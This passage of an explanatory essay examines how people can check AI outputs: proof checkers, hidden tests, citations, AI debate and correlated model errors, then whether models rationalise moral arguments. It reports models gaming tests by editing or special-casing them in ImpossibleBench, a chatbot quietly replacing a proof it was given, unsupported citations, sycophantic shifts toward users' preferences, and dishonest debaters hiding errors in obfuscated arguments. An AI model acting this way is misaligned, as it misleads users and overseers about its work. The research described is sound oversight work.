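De Moura, who created Lean, replied that the false proof had needed two different bugs at once, and that current versions of both programs would have stopped it. His team has since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. One of them, con-leche, accepted the Riemann proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The Riemann proof is also Claude's, but nobody has to take con-leche's reliability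 on Claude's word, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof.

The danger that a model will seek out such bugs unprompted is still mostly theoretical. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

### A verified theorem with an unverified explanation

Many AI proofs come with both a readable paper and Lean code. Checking the code does not check the paper, though readers may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the original gives 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it instead produced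 a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, even though the argument the chatbot had been given was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest result in the Lean code needs five and has a different proof. They argue that the code establishes the theorem, but that the paper's own reasoning still has to be refereed in the usual way. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

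A certificate for a model's conclusion doesn't show that the model's explanation is correct. This matters for anyone who reads the explanation to understand something, because they may remember it and apply it elsewhere. Sometimes people do the extra work of examining the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

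### Running the code

Few questions can be stated formally, so most readers need easier checks. A person who asks a model for a program can run it to see whether it works. For the inputs they try, they don't have to rely on the model's assurance that it works or on how tidy the code looks.

Passing a test is much stronger evidence when the model couldn't see the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions, for example by editing the tests or adding a special case for them. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 76% of the time on one set of tasks. Hiding the tests reduced this kind of cheating to nearly zero.

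Hidden tests still cover only some inputs. If a program fails on 1% of the inputs it will receive, 34 random tests have only a 29% chance of revealing the fault, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Random testing also tends to miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions, such as a leap day or an empty file. And if the user asks the same model to write the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the program and its tests.

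Passing tests may not be all the user wants, either. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real software projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but human reviewers found none of its work ready to use as it stood. The work often lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own. Newer models do much better, but tests still can't detect defects that nobody wrote a test for.

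### Looking up a source and repeating a calculation

A reader can open a cited source to check whether it exists and supports the sentence, without relying on the model's memory or honesty. This is worth doing even when the model has searched the web. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, about 30% of its individual statements had no support in the sources it cited.

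The reader then depends on the source, which may be wrong. Looking up a model's citations also doesn't reveal the sources it left out, so the evidence is still filtered. For a medical question, it is better to start from a systematic review, because the model didn't choose which studies went into it and the review has to report how they were found. A growing difficulty is that language models have written many web pages, and finding the page behind a model's claim adds little if another model wrote that page.

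Repeating a calculation is easier, and means the reader doesn't have to trust the model's arithmetic. Suppose a model tells a saver that putting away $200 a month for 30 years at a 7% annual return will produce about $244,000. A spreadsheet gives the same figure. But if prices rise by 3% a year, that sum will buy only what about $100,000 buys today. Repeating the calculation doesn't show that the model should have allowed for inflation. The saver also has to decide whether 7% is a sensible assumption.

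Asking the model to repeat a calculation can catch an occasional slip, because a random mistake is unlikely to recur in the same form, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes every time. Repeating the primality test makes it more reliable because the computer picks a new random number for each run. A model that misreads a tax rule, however, may misread it the same way every time.

### Setting two models against each other

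When none of these checks can settle a question, researchers have tried having someone else look for flaws. The idea has a precedent in mathematics. M-Phi's *Deductive proofs* (2012) connects transferability with the idea that a proof has a "built-in opponent". This opponent would object to any step that doesn't follow, so a good proof must have no such steps.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the advisor the wrong answer half the time, and the judge knows this could happen. Consultancy is closer to what an ordinary chatbot user experiences, except that most users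 don't expect to be misled.

In an early experiment, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people arguments for both possible answers to hard reading questions, followed by a round of counterarguments. People did about as well without the arguments as with them.

Debate worked better with longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about stories that the judges couldn't read, except for passages the debaters quoted. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, even though the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. Errors by the honest debater, who might improve with practice, caused 46% of the mistakes in debates. In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes came from the advisor obscuring the relevant evidence, and a more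 skilful advisor would presumably obscure it better.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the models more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues found the reverse when they trained a single model to win people's approval. In a debate, a model arguing for a false answer faces an equally persuasive opponent that has the advantage of being able to quote the truth.

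Part of this success came from a simpler check in the Khan experiment, where software marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, so judges didn't have to trust the models to quote accurately. Debate seems to help less when there is no hidden text to quote. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics and logic, the results were mixed.

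Real controversies are a harder test of debate, because judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single advisor. On COVID-19, the gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs but about 5 for the sceptics, who most needed correcting.

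Judges in all these experiments still had to decide which side had argued better, so their impressions mattered. An opponent is most useful when it finds something the judge can check directly. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians can turn to the page in question and see whether the step fails, so they don't have to trust those models.

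### When a false argument costs too much to refute

An opponent can help only by finding the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could prevent this with an "obfuscated argument", which has so many steps that nobody can tell which one is false.

Suppose a dishonest model claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. The honest model has run the Miller-Rabin test, which shows that the number is composite but doesn't reveal its factors. Finding them would take far too long, so the honest model can't identify which of the 1,000 claims is false. If the judge understood the test, the honest model could present the result and win. But a judge who understands only factors will hear one side give a complete argument while the other says only that it must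 contain a mistake somewhere.

The judge can't simply side with the objector, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long, correct argument. Checking 20 of the 1,000 steps at random would find the false one only 2% of the time.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this in 2025. In their version, one model breaks the problem into smaller claims, and the other only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest model can win such a debate without doing much more work than its opponent. The main assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 steps is wrong is not stable, and they would want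 models to look for arguments that are.

Ordinary arguments can have the same problem on a smaller scale. A model can produce a page of plausible considerations about a company's prospects in seconds, while an analyst may need a week to find the one that is badly wrong. An opposing model shortens that time if it can search as fast as the first model writes, but not if the facts needed to settle the matter are in records it can't access.

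### Are two models independent?

People often check one chatbot's answer by asking another. How much the second answer adds depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model asserts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and a reader starts at even odds. If their mistakes are independent, agreement between them has a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3, or 9, and the reader can be 90% confident. If the second model is a copy that always gives the same answer, the ratio is only 3, and the reader can be only 75% confident. If the second model repeats two thirds of the first one's false assertions, the ratio is about 4, and the reader can be 80% confident.

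Lean's checkers show how much a shared origin matters. The bug that let through the false disproof of Collatz was also in lean4lean, a third checker, because lean4lean's author had adapted that part from the official kernel. Running lean4lean as well would not have caught the error. Nanoda had a different bug, so once its author had fixed that, nanoda was a real safeguard.

Language models from different companies have much in common because they learn from much of the same text and from raters with similar tastes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

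Debate gets around part of this problem. Two copies of one model can oppose each other usefully because their instructions give them different goals, and the judge can see a flaw that one of them points out. But the copies have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the model hasn't learned that a particular antibiotic interacts with statins, the interaction won't come up in the debate. The copies have also learned the same things about what pleases people, so a judge who likes confident, tidy answers may find them equally convincing.

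A second model from another company is a better choice, and a source that doesn't learn from chatbot text or raters' preferences is better still. A pharmacist's drug interaction database, a calculator and the Lean proof checker's kernel all make mistakes, but they aren't especially prone to the mistakes that training for approval encourages.

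## What happens with moral and philosophical arguments, which no outside test settles?

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should spend $5,000 on a watch, and it replies with an argument against:

1. It would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid ruining a $5,000 watch.
2. How far away a child is makes no difference to whether you ought to save them.
3. A donation of $5,000 to a malaria charity would save a distant child's life.
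4. So it is wrong to buy the watch instead of making the donation.

The philosopher Peter Singer made an argument like this famous in 1972. The man can look up line 3 in published estimates of what charities achieve. The conclusion follows only if distance is the only difference between the two cases that might matter. With that added as a premise, a program such as Lean could check the logic. But he can't look up lines 1 and 2. If he accepts them, it is because they seem right to him. Philosophers call such a judgement an intuition.

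Raters also rely on their intuitions when they compare two moral arguments. Training for approval therefore rewards a model for finding premises that seem right to people, and a reader then judges the argument by whether its premises seem right. The student programmers who relied on a few simple tests were in a similar position, but the researchers could catch errors the students missed by using a much larger set of tests, which nobody has for ethics.

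### What Cohen learned at Oxford

Philosophers worried about this long before chatbots existed. In the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, G. A. Cohen recalls having to choose in 1961 between graduate study at Oxford and at Harvard. He picked Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. There he learned to sort truths into analytic ones, which are true just because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on something more. Then he read an article by Harvard's W. V. Quine, who denied that there were any analytic truths. Cohen didn't want to reject the article just because he disliked its conclusion, so he worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad.

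Most philosophers of Cohen's generation who had studied at Harvard sided with Quine in rejecting the analytic/synthetic distinction. Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence. He concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it is sound.

Cohen had reasons for his belief and had examined them, unlike someone who gets a belief by flipping a coin. But people at Harvard had also examined their reasons, and he couldn't honestly say that his were better. He turned this into a general argument. It isn't rational to believe one thing rather than a rival if you know you lack good reason to prefer it, and you lack good reason if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than the other side's. Many people can see that they lack good reason to prefer the religious and political beliefs they grew up with, so by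 this argument those beliefs are irrational. The argument doesn't apply to someone who grew up believing that the earth is round, because he can show that his grounds are better than a flat-earther's.

Cohen wasn't sure this argument was sound. He observed that if such beliefs have to go, "much more has to go with them", including a good deal of abstract theory. Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, holds that the argument is fallacious. An obvious objection is that a belief's cause is different from its justification, so Oxford may have caused Cohen to notice good reasons. That could well be true, but a Harvard philosopher can make the same claim about Harvard.

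Cohen's conclusion is about holding the belief in preference to its rival. He finds no fault in the arguments he learned at Oxford, but he can no longer be confident that he assessed the two sets of arguments correctly, because equally able people assessed them differently and he can find no explanation except where each of them studied.

Cohen could only imagine the version of himself who went to Harvard. A chatbot user can come close to meeting the version of herself who asked a different question by requesting the best case on each side. If both cases convince her, the way she happened to phrase her first question may have shaped her view, as the choice of university shaped Cohen's.

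### Greene on rights and emotions

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), the psychologist Joshua Greene made a more aggressive argument, against deontology as a whole. Deontologists think that people have rights and duties that can make an action wrong even if it would do the most good, whereas consequentialists think that only an action's consequences ultimately matter. Greene called deontology "a kind of moral confabulation", meaning that its defenders make up reasons for judgements that their emotions have already produced.

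Outside moral and philosophical argument, people certainly give reasons that didn't cause their choices. In one experiment, shoppers chose among pairs of tights and explained their choice by the knit or the sheerness. The pairs were identical, and people had tended to choose from the right-hand side. Another experiment involved a patient whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected. Researchers showed a snow scene to the right half and only a chicken claw to the left half, which controls speech. The patient's left hand picked out a picture of a shovel, and the patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

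Greene thinks something similar happens with runaway trolleys. Most people would divert a trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Greene cites brain scans and other experiments to argue that the thought of pushing someone sets off an emotional alarm, but the thought of flipping a switch doesn't. The alarm feels absolute, and philosophers then explain the feeling by saying the stranger has a right not to be pushed. Greene exempts consequentialism because he thinks people can reach its distinctive conclusions only by weighing harms and benefits.

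Greene is attacking the belief that pushing the stranger is wrong and the intuition behind it. His attack also affects arguments, because deontologists use intuitions like this one as premises. Their reasoning from the intuition to a theory of rights might be valid, but if his attack succeeds, its premise would be unsupported.

The best-known reply is Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), which points out that an emotional reaction isn't unreliable just because it is emotional. Psychologists can call a mental shortcut sloppy when they know the right answers and see that it misses them, but in ethics people disagree about what the right answers are. The alarm's evolutionary origin doesn't help Greene either, because evolution presumably also produced the abilities we use to weigh consequences and to do mathematics and science.

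Berker thinks Greene's best argument is that the alarm responds to something morally irrelevant, namely how up close and personal the harm is. But the claim that this is morally irrelevant is a moral intuition, not a finding from brain scans, and Greene has to rely on it to discredit other moral intuitions. Berker concludes that the neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument. Greene later defended the relevance of such research to ethics in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014).

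Anyone who wants to debunk a model's moral arguments faces Berker's problem too. Kahane's pattern of argument needs the premise that the process does not track the truth, and in ethics that premise is partly a moral judgement. Sometimes the judgement is easy. If a chatbot hears about a quarrel and always clears the person telling the story of blame, almost everyone will agree that it is responding to something irrelevant. The judgement is much harder when nearly all raters like an argument, since they may like it because it is right.

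### Looking for reasons afterwards

Cohen and Greene both cast doubt on beliefs, while Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, focus more on how people handle the arguments. Their example is Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it. She thinks a man who can't count shouldn't be selling newspapers, that some of his papers were wet last week, and that everybody else would keep the money. If she had seen someone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

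This is rationalisation in their sense. Something that isn't evidence for a conclusion makes a person favour it, then distorts their search for reasons and their judgement of how good those reasons are. They suggest two questions to diagnose it. Would Dana have stayed about as confident without these particular reasons, perhaps by finding others? And would she have thought the reasons good enough if she hadn't wanted the money?

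Intelligence and training don't seem to protect people. In one set of studies, professional philosophers were as prone as other people to judge moral dilemmas differently depending on the order they read them in. They were also at least as likely to then endorse general principles that fitted the judgements the order had produced.

Small distortions can add up, because a moral argument depends on many separate judgements of what is plausible. Suppose someone weighs five considerations that actually favour neither side, but their preference for the conclusion makes each one seem to raise its odds by a factor of 1.3. Together, the five multiply the odds by 1.3 to the fifth power, or about 3.7, so a person who should have stayed at 50% ends up 79% confident without making any large mistake.

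Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider the objection that rationalisation doesn't matter, because other philosophers will judge an argument by its quality however it was produced. They accept that a rationaliser can happen to find a good argument, and that a profession may benefit from stubborn advocates. But they reply that rationalisers end up overconfident, even when the evidence favours their conclusion. Criticism also becomes less useful, because a person whose stated reasons fail will just look for new ones. And philosophers can't be relied on to reject the bad arguments, since quality is hard to judge in philosophy and many of them may be biased in the same direction.

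So they target a person's confidence in their own assessment of the argument. That confidence can be too high even if the argument is good. This criticism avoids the genetic fallacy for the same reason that Christensen's worry about the drugged coffee does.

### Do models rationalise?

It is hard to find out what a person would have thought if they had wanted something else, but researchers can rerun a model's conversation with a detail changed. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, with 48,000 simulated conversations covering 200 dilemmas and four models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against, and asked what to do. In some versions, the user also said which option they preferred.

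Three of the models moved toward the user's preference, by up to 6.5% of the scale's length on average. Claude showed no significant shift. Another language model, acting as judge, also found more language designed to justify the user's view after the user had stated one. Tennant and colleagues conclude that models adapt both their verdicts and their reasons to the user.

The order of the reasons mattered more than the user's preference. When the researchers swapped the reasons for and against, the models switched between recommending the action and advising against it in 13% to 22% of cases. Some of these switches may be random, since the researchers ran each conversation only once. But chance wouldn't explain the models' tendency to favour whichever reason came last.

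Tennant and colleagues compare a model that gives opposite advice on the same facts to one that outputs 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. At least one answer must be wrong, and they could establish this without knowing the right answer to any dilemma, though the inconsistency doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Better reasoning or a better style?

A model might still learn to reason better about ethics from training that rewards good moral arguments. Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's style improves more easily than its judgement.

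In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 replies from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and one about stealing food. Other language models sorted the replies into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, people at Stage 4 about rules and social order, and people at Stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles such as universal rights. About half of human adults reason mostly at Stage 4, and about 20% at Stages 5 and 6. In the study, 86% of the models' replies were at Stages 5 and 6. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters averaged 5.17 on the six-stage scale.

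Some models also gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage better. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them.

The scores don't establish this, because a person who was thinking carefully might well appeal to principles in all six dilemmas too. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the top stages closely resemble what developers train models to produce, so their interpretation may be circular. They also can't prove what caused the pattern, as they acknowledge. The type of training had no significant effect on the stage scores (p = 0.065), and the study compared only finished models. The mismatches between justification and choice are better evidence, because they count against a model even if one rejects Kohlberg's stages, but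 for most of the models, reasons and choices broadly agreed.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind ran a more direct test by training a model. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that in each one a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small Gemma model then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded it for the arguments that won.

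Before training, the model's judgments of arguments matched people's fairly well. On pairs that human raters had scored, it agreed with them 78.5% of the time when it gave a consistent answer, and 93.3% of the time when their preference was strongest. The researchers then tested the trained model on problems from other sources.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
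| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator in both versions of a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but it still sided with whoever told the story, accepted users' assumptions somewhat more often and got slightly worse at fables. Its style changed a lot. It used "must" and "should" more and "because" and "though" less, whichever ethical theory it was arguing from. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will take the easiest premise to find, which is the one in the user's question. If the man with the watch had written that he'd earned a treat, such a model might have started its argument from that claim.

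The study used one small model, which judged its own work, and no person rated the arguments it wrote after training. The drop on the fables was also small. So the study doesn't rule out that rewarding good arguments can improve moral judgement. But the model did improve at what the training could easily measure, and a user who tested it by swapping the options would have been reassured.

Like a reader who checks only validity, the logic program could confirm that two duties conflicted but could not determine which was more important. For that, the training relied on the judge's sense of a good argument.

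### A sincere adviser with a mistaken view

This can happen even when the developer has good intentions. Suppose a company wants its model to be good at ethics, so it asks moral philosophers to grade the model's arguments and trains it on their grades. Even if the philosophers grade as honestly and as well as they can, the model will learn to produce arguments that convince moral philosophers, and if they share a mistake, it will learn to argue for that mistake.

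Philosophers have shared serious mistakes before. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention that Kant argued in 1797 that women and servants shouldn't have the vote. If a company had hired its graders in Kant's day, many of them might have found this plausible, and the company would have rewarded the model for making the case better than Kant did. The model could have done so without saying anything its makers thought false. Someone who doubted that women should be excluded could have consulted the model as the wisest adviser available and been persuaded to give up those doubts.

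People's moral views have often changed because someone kept objecting before they could answer the arguments on the other side. A very persuasive model might win those objectors over early. If the model's moral view were false, the people best placed to notice would be the ones whose minds it had changed, and there would be no equivalent of the proof checker that would eventually catch a false theorem.

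### Would human arguments survive the same objection?

A defender of the model's arguments can reply that this objection proves too much. Human philosophers also look for premises that will seem right to their colleagues, journals publish the arguments that referees find convincing, and intuitions are the only test of those arguments. If selection for approval debunks a chatbot's case against buying the watch, it should also debunk Singer's, as well as both the case for votes for women and the case against. The debunker's own argument may also fail, because, as Srinivasan notes, debunkers rely on premises about what knowledge requires, and those premises seem open to the same attack.

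This is a strong reply to anyone who claims that intuitions are worthless. It is weaker against the claim that training makes them less useful as a test, because a test's usefulness depends on how many attempts someone has made to pass it. Suppose a reader initially thinks a moral conclusion is equally likely to be true or false. Each draft argument for it has a 50% chance of seeming right to her if the conclusion is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. Suppose also that each draft succeeds or fails independently, and that she sees only a draft that has already passed with people like her.

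| Drafts tried | Chance that one passes, true conclusion | Chance that one passes, false conclusion | Confidence the reader should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 70% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 53% |

Her intuitions are equally good in every row. A philosopher who spends a year revising a paper may be in the middle row, so human arguments lose some force too, and perhaps readers should trust them less than they do. A model that developers trained by rewarding a great many of its replies could be in the bottom row or well below it. The numbers are invented, and a model that learned from centuries of philosophical debate may propose good arguments more often than a person would. But the example shows how someone can debunk a model's moral arguments to a greater degree than everyone else's.

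The objection also doesn't undermine the intuitions people had before they read the argument. Almost everyone already believed, without a chatbot convincing them, that they shouldn't let a child drown to save a watch. But the selection does weaken a reader's confidence that an argument must be good because each of its steps seemed right.

### The watch and the pond

A debunker will probably accept line 1 of the four-line argument, for the reason just given, and focus on line 2 and the unstated premise that no other difference matters. The pond and the charity differ in other ways. The man may be the only person who can reach the child in the pond, but millions of people could give to the charity. He will probably come across a drowning child at most once in his life, whereas the charity will need another $5,000 tomorrow. Distance is the easiest difference to dismiss. If raters preferred arguments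 that seemed inescapable, training would have favoured naming distance and omitting the others.

The debunker also has to explain why a model would tell a man who wants a watch not to buy it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis use Singer's argument as an example of an argument that persuades people against their wishes, since presumably few of the philosophers it convinced wanted to give up their restaurant meals. Flattery is a poor explanation for unwelcome advice. But the raters who shaped the model weren't being asked to give up anything, so they may have liked the generous answer.

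The defender can grant all of this and point to what the man has learned about his own views. The man thinks it would be wrong to let the child drown and fine to buy the watch, and he can't name a difference he is willing to defend between the cases. If there really is no such difference, at least one of his two beliefs is false. He doesn't have to trust the model to see this, because both beliefs are his own. He also doesn't have to assume that his intuitions are reliable, since two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, wherever they came from.

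This is the best case for a model's moral arguments, and it works for much of philosophy, where many good arguments expose a conflict among things people already believe. But exposing the conflict doesn't show the man which belief to give up. Greene describes a student who starts out sure that people should do whatever produces the most good. The teacher mentions the stranger on the bridge, and the student comes to believe in rights. Then the teacher adds that the trolley is heading for the detonator of a nuclear bomb, and the welfare of society seems important again. Both examples reveal a real conflict, but the student's opinion depends on which one the teacher used last. A chatbot also chooses its examples and when to use them, and the models that Tennant and colleagues tested themselves tended to favour whatever came last.

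The man also has to check that there is no relevant difference, and the reply can't establish that, just as the list of failed divisions couldn't establish that 2,047 is prime. He has to look for differences himself, or ask someone who has read Singer and wasn't persuaded. Suppose he decides that being the only person who can help is what matters. He can test this by imagining ten other adults around the pond, all doing nothing. If he still thinks he ought to wade in, he needs a better reason for buying the watch.
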